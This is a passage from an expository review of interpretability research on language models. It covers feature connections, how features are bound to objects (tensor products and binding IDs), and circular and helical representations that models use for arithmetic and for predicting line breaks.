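Effectiveness also helped explain a feature that is active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights come from word positions, but the contributions from position along two paths almost cancel out. The important weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. The attention heads provide similar input at line breaks and at other whitespace, and these negative weights keep the feature below its threshold at other whitespace. The feature thus combines two sources of information, much as the "hot dog" neuron does, and one of them can keep it inactive.

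The model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats. Many virtual weights are therefore unnecessary, and ignoring them makes the model easier to interpret.

But 30% of 331 million is about 99 million weights, for a model with only one layer. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, although some of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimated that the most helpful 2.43% of the weights, or about eight million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

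Better units of description could still change this. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words can each precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin words. This rule takes a million weights between individual tokens but only one between the two groups. Turner and colleagues suspect that such groupings would give a much simpler description, but they have not found one that works for the whole model. Interference weights are also the main reason Anthropic's researchers have concentrated on graphs of how features interact on single prompts.

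### Predicting which features change behavior

Connections between features can be useful even without a complete description of the model. In its May 2026 updates, Anthropic's interpretability team compared two features for the color green that were both active on the same token in a question about the color of grass. Similar texts activated the two features most strongly, and both favored similar output tokens. Suppressing the first feature did not change the answer, but suppressing the second changed it from "Green" to "Red".

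The team ranked the two features' connections by virtual weight, adjusted for how often the connected features were active together, which reduces the influence of interference weights. The first feature led mainly to features for color codes on web pages, and the second led to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when the model is asked for a color code. When the team asked for the code for green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

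The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one feature in each group that changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 means that the correct feature always came first and guessing gives 0.5 on average, the results were:

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
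|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it favors | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the favored output tokens did, but even the best result is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. Ten groups are also too few to estimate the gain precisely. To find out what a feature does, researchers still have to change it and run the model.

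## How features are bound to the right object

A model that only added features could not tell some scenes apart. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, the sum of a vector for "duck" and a vector for "capybara" describes a scene with both animals. The sum is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck, because x + y = y + x. Thorpe's eight-unit code for colored shapes fails with two objects for the same reason. To separate such cases, a network needs binding, a way of recording which property belongs to which object or which item plays which role.

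### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this kind of problem to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. If thoughts consist of symbols arranged like the words of a sentence, these two thoughts contain the same symbols in different places, so a mind that can form one can form the other. But if each thought is a pattern of activity without such parts, a network could learn one pattern and not the other, and systematicity would depend on how the network happened to be trained.

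Engineers can build a neural network that manipulates symbols, but this would not rescue connectionism, the view that neural networks offer an alternative to symbolic theories of the mind. *Systematicity redux* presents connectionism with a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism is inadequate. If they explain it by implementing a symbolic "language of thought", connectionism only describes how the brain runs that symbolic system.

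### A small tensor product

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) showed how a network can represent structure with patterns of activity alone. His method multiplies every feature of an item by every feature of its role, then adds up the results for all the items. He had presented a short version of the paper in 1987, before Fodor and Pylyshyn's article.

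Suppose the features are "bird", "rodent" and "swims", so that a duck is (1, 0, 1) and a capybara is (0, 1, 1). Let the role "top" be (1, 0) and the role "bottom" be (0, 1). A duck on a capybara then gives six numbers:

| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0 |
| Rodent | 0 | 1 |
| Swims | 1 | 1 |

For a capybara on a duck, the first two rows trade places, so the two scenes now have different representations.

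Each number in the table belongs to a unit that stands for a feature in a particular role. Hinton used such role-specific units in 1986 and considered the objection that they are wasteful because John needs a separate pattern for every role. He answered that recall often depends on the combination of feature and role. For example, looking up every word that contains c, i and p anywhere is an inefficient way to fill the gap in "c-ip". A unit for "c in first place" narrows the search immediately.

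Tensor products also work when the roles are patterns over several units. If "top" is (0.6, 0.8) and "bottom" is (0.8, −0.6), the "bird" row for a duck on a capybara becomes (0.6, 0.8). Its inner product with "top" is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its inner product with "bottom" is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the bird is on top. Doing the same for the other two rows recovers the full patterns for the duck and the capybara. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1.

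The disadvantage of tensor products is their size, since an item vector and a role vector with 1,000 numbers each produce a million products. Later researchers compressed the products back to the original size, which makes the readout approximate. Wattenberg and Viégas also point out that 10,000 features would have 100 million possible pairs, and a pair such as "inspiring" with "architecture" could be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to learn. They describe mixed evidence on whether trained networks use tensor products, with some signs in recurrent networks and largely negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

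Researchers still disagreed about whether tensor products answer the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several that their designers or others had put forward as answers, and says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. The method proves that a network can represent both scenes with the same parts. But Smolensky chose the rule for combining them, and a network free to learn any code might not adopt it. A critic can also argue that a code with recoverable parts and roles implements symbols.

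### Adding through different matrices

A cheaper method sends each item through its own matrix before adding. The ordered pair (x, y) becomes

r = Ax + By

Suppose "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1, 0, 0). A is applied to the animal on top and leaves its vector unchanged, while B is applied to the animal below and swaps the first two entries with the last two. Adding the results gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for a duck on a capybara and (0, 1, 1, 0) for a capybara on a duck. Without A and B, the sum would be (1, 1, 0, 0) in both cases.

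With more dimensions, the roles do not need separate entries. A and B can be random rotations, in which case both animals spread over the whole vector. To read feature i of the animal on top, take the inner product with Avᵢ:

⟨r, Avᵢ⟩ = ⟨Ax, Avᵢ⟩ + ⟨By, Avᵢ⟩ ≈ aᵢ

A rotation preserves inner products, so the first term equals ⟨x, vᵢ⟩, which is approximately aᵢ. The second term is small because A and B turn vectors in unrelated directions. Using Bvᵢ instead gives the feature's value for the animal below. The space now has to hold two copies of every feature, which increases interference, and a list of ten items would need ten copies.

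Attention heads do something similar when they transform what they copy and add it to the current token's stream. If Olah is right that prev(X) is a fixed linear transformation of X, a token that carries both its own features and its predecessor's uses additive binding. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the resemblance is loose. A single head's matrix can transmit only some directions, and training does not guarantee that different heads write to unrelated directions.

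### Echo features

Additive binding would affect what a sparse autoencoder finds. Suppose that an activation z combines the current token's features, with strengths aᵢ, and the previous token's, with strengths bᵢ:

z = x + Ay = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Avᵢ)

If there are m features, z is a sparse sum of 2m directions, with one direction per feature for the current token and another for the previous token. A good dictionary would contain all of them. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies echo features. Some of the near-duplicates in real dictionaries may be echo features. If a single matrix maps many features onto their apparent duplicates, the duplicates probably come from binding.

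Echoes could also explain why a direction that predicts a behavior sometimes fails to control it. Let v be the direction for toxic language, at right angles to its echo Av, and suppose the model's tendency to write a toxic word next is

3⟨z, v⟩ + ⟨z, Av⟩

so that the current word matters three times as much as the previous one. Now suppose a researcher trains a probe only on neutral words such as "the". At those words the current token is never toxic, so the probe learns Av, and it may predict toxic text well. In a passage where both readings are 1, the tendency is 4. Subtracting Av lowers the probe's reading from 1 to 0 but the tendency only from 4 to 3. To bring the tendency to 0, the researcher has to remove v as well.

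Several teams have reported that the best direction for predicting a behavior differs from the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest echoes as a plausible explanation, but they had not tested it. A simpler possibility is that the probe detects something that accompanies the behavior without causing it.

### Binding IDs

A transformer can also leave two items at their own tokens and record that they belong together. One token could store the other's position, like a pointer in a program, or both could store the same identifier.

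Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for identifiers in LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Their main task told the model, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the activations at each name and country are a sum of two vectors, one for the content and one for a binding ID:

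activation at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(2)

Alice and France would carry the ID for the first pair, Bob and Thailand the ID for the second. To isolate the IDs, the researchers averaged the activations at the first and second countries over 500 samples and subtracted one average from the other. The contents cancel out, which leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference at France and subtracting it at Thailand should exchange the IDs, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The researchers did the same for the names, which have their own ID vectors, and measured how often the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA still preferred the originally correct answer:

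| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

A model guessing between the two cities would have scored about 50%, so the scores near zero mean that the model almost always chose the other person's city. In the fourth row, two changes that each made the answers wrong cancelled out when combined, as expected if the model only checks whether the IDs match.

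The IDs were partly independent of the task. In a task with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with other vectors. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the same task, 71% with IDs from a task about colored shapes, and 31% with random vectors, about the same as guessing. Mixtures of ID vectors also worked as IDs, but the model confused two IDs that were close together. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, although they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

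### Finding one item among twenty

Feng and Steinhardt's texts contained only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone was not enough. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on ten tasks. In a short version of one task, the model reads who loves which food or drink and then answers a question about one person. The researchers ran it on two texts:

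| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| The question is about | Tim | Ann |

They then took the residual stream at the last token of the second text and put it in place of the corresponding vector in the original run. The new answer reveals what this vector contains:

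- If it contains the place in the list, here the second, the model should answer "jam".
- If it contains the name "Ann", the model should look up Ann in the original text and answer "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer "pie", the model should find "pie" in the original text and give that answer. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

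In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, a group's place in the list determined the answer almost by itself at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were off by only a few places. The name and the pointer were more precise there. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same U-shaped curve in this model. Feng and Steinhardt found that models confuse close IDs, which would explain these small errors if neighboring groups in the middle of a long list have IDs that are close together.

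The model needs the pointer because a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can receive information about Tim, so the model can answer what Tim loves by matching his name there. But "Tim" comes too early to receive anything about tea. To answer who loves tea, the model has to find the group first and then carry a pointer back to "Tim". Consistent with this explanation, the models relied mainly on the name when the answer came last in its group and on the pointer when it came first.

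The third test above cannot distinguish a pointer from the answer itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. After the transfer, the model did not output "cod", because the pointer had no such word to retrieve in the original text. When they transferred the vector from one layer later, the model did output "cod", so it had already retrieved the word by that layer.

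They summarized the mixture in a formula for the score of each place i in the list:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places that the position, the name and the pointer indicate. N is a bell curve around p that is wider when p is near the middle of the list, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights for the name and the pointer vary with their places. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula on 70% of their data, then compared its predicted probabilities with Gemma's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The formula averaged 0.95. A version that put all the probability on place p averaged 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all 20 places as equally likely.

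The first number, which the abstract describes as 95% agreement, is calculated from distributions that are each averaged over 150 pairs of texts and include only the candidate answers in the list. It is not the share of answers that the formula gets right. The formula therefore describes Gemma's average behavior well, but could be much worse at predicting individual answers.

Longer texts made binding less reliable. With about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the name had less effect. Information about position almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could be why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

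### Where binding comes from

Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out whether binding depends on a network's design or on its training data (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). In one task, the input was two pairs of arbitrary tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the network had to produce the second token of that pair. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Li and Webb swapped the binding IDs, as Feng and Steinhardt had done, and counted how often the answer changed to the second token of the other pair.

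The answer always switched if any token could play either role during training, but only 44% of the time if each token was always a name or always an attribute. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and near 100% with every larger vocabulary. In a second task, networks had to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. Exchanging the vectors for the two patterns had almost no effect after training on 200 examples, but always switched the answer after training on 100,000 or more.

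A network without attention also reached 100% on both tasks. This is weaker evidence than the result for transformers because the network has no separate activations for each token, so Li and Webb had to add the vector to its whole hidden state. The result shows that the vector controls the answer, but not that it labels a particular item. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how such a network implements the mechanism.

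These results support part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The architecture alone does not guarantee systematicity, since the same design became systematic with some training data and not with other data. But varied examples were enough for the network to learn a reusable code for roles without built-in symbols.

### Predicting failures from angles

A model that can bind concepts in general may still fail on particular combinations. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which ones from the angles between the concepts' directions, without running the model on the combined question. For n directions, their measure of interference is

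max over i of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over all j other than i

For two directions, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at right angles and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

They used three kinds of task. In the first, small transformers translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the second, language models answered two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. The directions came from the separate questions of who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. In the third, language models recalled facts in ten languages, and the researchers compared the activation for the English version of a fact with directions typical of the other language. For the last two tasks, they kept only examples where the model could handle the parts separately.

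They ranked the examples by interference and scored how well the ranking placed failures first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the model's failure rate. Some of the results were:

| Task and model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, 12-dimensional transformer trained on 4% of them | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
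| Two-step questions, OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

For facts, the ranking beat chance in 29 of 30 model-language combinations. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, perhaps because it learned many facts directly from Chinese text and does not need to combine an English fact with a language.

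The angles help identify difficult questions but explain only a small part of the failures. For Llama's two-step questions, interference had a correlation of −0.21 with answering correctly, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Lu and colleagues also averaged the questions in groups and reported a correlation with a magnitude of 0.855 in the main text and 0.885 in the appendix. These figures make the relationship look much stronger because averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions.

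The result also depends on how Lu and colleagues prepared the activations, which form clusters by type of question. They subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation changed sign to +0.18 and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. They reasonably attribute this to the clusters differing in both typical angle and difficulty. Within each cluster, more overlap still went with more failures. But anyone using the method on a new model has to identify suitable clusters first.

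Angles and failures could also have a common cause in the training data. Lu and colleagues trained 75 small transformers on the same commands with different random seeds, and tested whether each model's failures matched its own angles better than the other models' angles. When the 75 sets of angles were ranked from worst to best match, a model's own set came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, so most of the predictive information was common to models trained on the same data. Nobody has yet changed the angle between two concepts in a language model and measured whether the model then combines them better.

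Garg and colleagues showed that overlapping features can be harmless if the model reads each one with a suitable vector. Lu and colleagues do not dispute this, but argue that real models read features imperfectly and from noisy activations. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of c, the shortest vector that reads one and ignores the other has length 1/√(1 − c²), and it magnifies noise by the same factor. This factor is 1.15 for c = 0.5 and 2.3 for c = 0.9. A model with ideal reading vectors would therefore lose little from moderate overlap, but one that read each feature with the feature's own direction would have an error of c whenever the other feature was fully active.

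The association between overlap and failure suggests that language models do worse than the ideal. In OLMo and Qwen, however, the association weakened slightly among the 10% of two-step questions with the most overlap. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the concepts in these questions may support each other, like the correlated words in Prieto and colleagues' network.

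## How models calculate with circles and curves

A feature that is a single direction can vary only in strength. That works for "is in French", but there are twelve months, and none is a stronger version of another. Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone arrange the months in a circle. Several teams have since tested whether language models calculate with circles and other curves.

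### Features that need more than one dimension

Any group of directions could be called a multi-dimensional feature, so researchers need a way to tell which groups belong together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two simpler parts. The parts must either vary independently, as in their example of latitude and longitude, or never be active together, like separate directions for breeds of dog. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

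A circle is irreducible. A point on it has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. At most points both are nonzero, so they are often active together. Both facts remain true when the circle is rotated. Real activations rarely fit the definition of irreducibility exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each candidate fit it.

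Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circle for days of the week ranked 9th, the circle for years of the 20th century ranked 15th, and the circle for months ranked 28th. The researchers do not know why they found so few other groups that people could interpret.

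The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 about days and 143 about months. At the token for the starting day or month, the researchers moved the activation to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore use the circle to identify the starting day or month, but the test does not show how they add the given number of days or months to it.

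### Adding by rotation

An obvious way to add months is to rotate around a circle. If the months are 30 degrees apart, with January at 30 degrees and December at 360, then August is at 240 degrees. Adding five months means rotating another 150 degrees, to 390. A full turn is 360 degrees, so 390 degrees is the same point as 30 degrees, which is January, and the calculation needs no separate step to cross into the new year.

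A network stores coordinates instead of angles. August is (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.5, −0.87), and five months is (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5). Adding these vectors does not give January, because the sum points halfway between them, at 195 degrees. The network needs products:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The first line gives 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 (after rounding), and the second gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees. To read out the answer, the network can take the inner product of this point with each month's vector. January scores highest, at 1, while December and February score 0.87 and July scores −1.

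Neurons add their inputs, but a nonlinearity lets them approximate multiplication. For example, four ReLU neurons can compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which always has the same sign as xy. Attention can also multiply, since a head scales what it copies by an attention weight that depends on other features.

The cleanest case of addition by rotation is a network trained on nothing else. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that learned modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number. With 113 as that number, which is the version *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes, 100 + 20 = 7. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps of the algorithm:

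1. The embedding turns a and b into cosines and sines at a few frequencies.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them into the cosine and sine of a + b.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies ω.

The network needs several frequencies because a single wave separates the candidates poorly. A wave that makes one cycle over the 113 numbers gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbors 0.998. A wave with 40 cycles gives the neighbors −0.61, but it gives 0.99 to a number 17 places away. The one-cycle wave gives that number only 0.59. Each wave gives high scores to different wrong answers, so the correct answer stands out when the scores are added.

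Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and by removing individual frequencies. They also explained grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to solve new problems long after it has memorized its training examples. The rotation mechanism grew gradually before this sudden improvement, and the network later discarded what it had memorized.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), small networks trained with different settings can learn a different circuit for the same task. One such circuit, called the Pizza algorithm, adds the vectors to get the angle halfway between them, then doubles that angle. For August plus five months, it doubles 195 degrees to get 390.

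### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating its circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from moving activations between prompts at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. Transferring the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". In the other direction, a transfer from the question about August made an addition prompt produce 14. A circle of months could not produce this result, because 2 and 14 would be the same point on it. The model also often computed the right sum when its answer was wrong. Among transfers from questions it had answered incorrectly, such as twenty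 months after October, 63% produced the correct sum (here 30).

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the feed-forward layer, perform most of the computation for addition at layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The same neurons also add months, weekdays and hours. They use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

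This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions, although they used a slightly older Llama. They changed the circle at the month's own token, where the model reads its input, while Feucht and colleagues examined the last token, where the model does the addition. A circle for the answer appeared reliably there only in layers 22–25, after the model had computed the sum. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that count forward, so other models might still rotate the months directly.

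### A helix for ordinary numbers

The decimal circles also appear when language models add plain numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the activation for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix. The circles would add 36 and 59 like this:

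| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

Without noise, the last row and the line could be enough to identify 95, since the line can rule out 195. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. The circles with shorter periods are therefore useful for finding the exact digit, once the circle with period 100 has given the approximate size.

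To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic nine-dimensional summary of the activations, so the model probably represents more about numbers than the helix captures.

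In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14–18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that layers 14–18 use the cosine and sine formulas above, but they could not isolate that calculation. The evidence for the inputs and outputs of these layers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for rotation.

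### Rotation or lookup table?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces which features influenced which others when Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku processed single prompts. For addition, it describes two parallel paths and no helix. One path estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit. If the estimate for 36 + 59 is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. One feature on the second path is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers that end in 5 more likely. A review of the paper compares such features to memorized multiplication tables.

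The two accounts largely agree about what the models represent. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and a slow wave or a line gives a rough estimate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons for the last digit of the sum in Llama 3.1 8B, so the features are not unique to Anthropic's model or method. *Close enough?*, a 2026 study of multiplication errors, cites earlier work which found that slow and fast waves play different roles.

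The lookup-table and rotation accounts differ on how the model gets from the inputs to the sum. A lookup table needs an entry for every pair of last digits, or 55 entries if order doesn't matter, while a rotation applies one formula to every pair. Other researchers have argued for a third account, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each handle some of the cases.

The neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied suggest that these descriptions are more similar than they seem. Each neuron responds to a repeating pattern of input pairs, much like a heuristic. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons for each period add up to a vector that points to 22 on that period's circle. Together the neurons have the effect of a rotation, although no single neuron performs one. A method that looks for sparse features could break such a calculation into pieces that resemble table entries.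 We don't know whether this happened in Claude, because nobody has compared the two descriptions on the same model in enough detail. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their examples are successes, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model with well-formed circular representations of numbers can still be bad at arithmetic. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, that clearly represented the last digits of both inputs but barely represented the last digit of their sum. Improving the representation did not stop accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) similarly finds periodic number features in every kind of language model it examined, but numbers could be linearly separated by remainder only with certain data,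 tokenizers and optimizers.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives the most complete account of a calculation with curves. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, even though the model receives tokens and not their lengths in characters. In the main example, the limit is about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". A space and the word would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line.

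When the researchers averaged the activations for each number of characters in the line, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. A linear readout also explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, but this doesn't mean that the model represents the count as a single direction.

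A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line and giving each count its own direction. A line would need either tiny steps or very long vectors, and separate directions would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths and separates counts that are far apart, although neighboring counts are still hard to tell apart.

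Curvature also makes it possible to compare two counts. Suppose an attention head has to notice when a line of width k is nearly full at count i. If each count were a single number, the head's score would be proportional to i × k, which just keeps growing. Now put the counts on a circle, 2 degrees apart, and let the head's matrix rotate one of them by 10 degrees. The score becomes

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

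which peaks when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. The peak is blunt, since the score is still 0.985 with none or ten remaining, but the extra dimensions of the real curve can sharpen it.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this. In the residual stream, the directions for the current count and the line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices transform them so that the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A single head gives an ambiguous signal. For example, one responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

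The last step is simpler because, late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions. One weighted sum is then enough to determine whether the word fits. On real text, this sum ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

The researchers tested the account in three ways. Removing the six-dimensional space greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Substituting a different count in the "aluminum" example changed whether the model broke the line. The third test used a kind of optical illusion. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the line break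 and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The disruptive pairs were mainly symbols from code, and they tended to be the ones that drew the heads' attention away.

The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same activations. Explaining one head with features requires a table of connections between every count feature and every width feature, while explaining it with the curve requires one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax". But they found the curve only after using the features to locate it, and they knew which quantity to plot. Locating a curve and choosing what to plot would both be harder for a concept without an obvious scale.

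### Do curves refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Circles and curves contradict the claim that every feature is one direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, while accepting that directions approximate many features well. But the other half of the hypothesis, that an activation is a sum of features, survives. Engels and colleagues write the sum as

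x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is a short list of numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix with one column for each of them. A feature with a single column is an ordinary direction, and a month has two columns. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the same idea geometrically, as a sum of nearly perpendicular shapes of which only some are straight. This extends the hypothesis in the way Olah had proposed.

It is less clear that every circle is one feature. Seven days on a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so an inner product with Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for its neighbors, and a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. The circle could be seven ordinary features whose directions overlap in an orderly way, like the months in Prieto and colleagues' network. Evidence that the points between the days mean something would favor a single feature.

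Engels and colleagues had some evidence of this. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. But clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day elsewhere.

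When a prompt could mean either Monday or Tuesday, the activation usually stayed near one of the two days and moved toward the center of the circle, so the gaps between days did not represent uncertainty either. Moving the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday words themselves, but Gupta and colleagues say researchers do not yet fully understand why some regions are less sensitive than others.

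The results favor seven separate states for the days of the week, which is perhaps unsurprising since there are only seven days. They don't establish whether models also use separate states for continuous quantities, and Gupta and colleagues suggest testing color next.

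## Tracing chains of features in large language models

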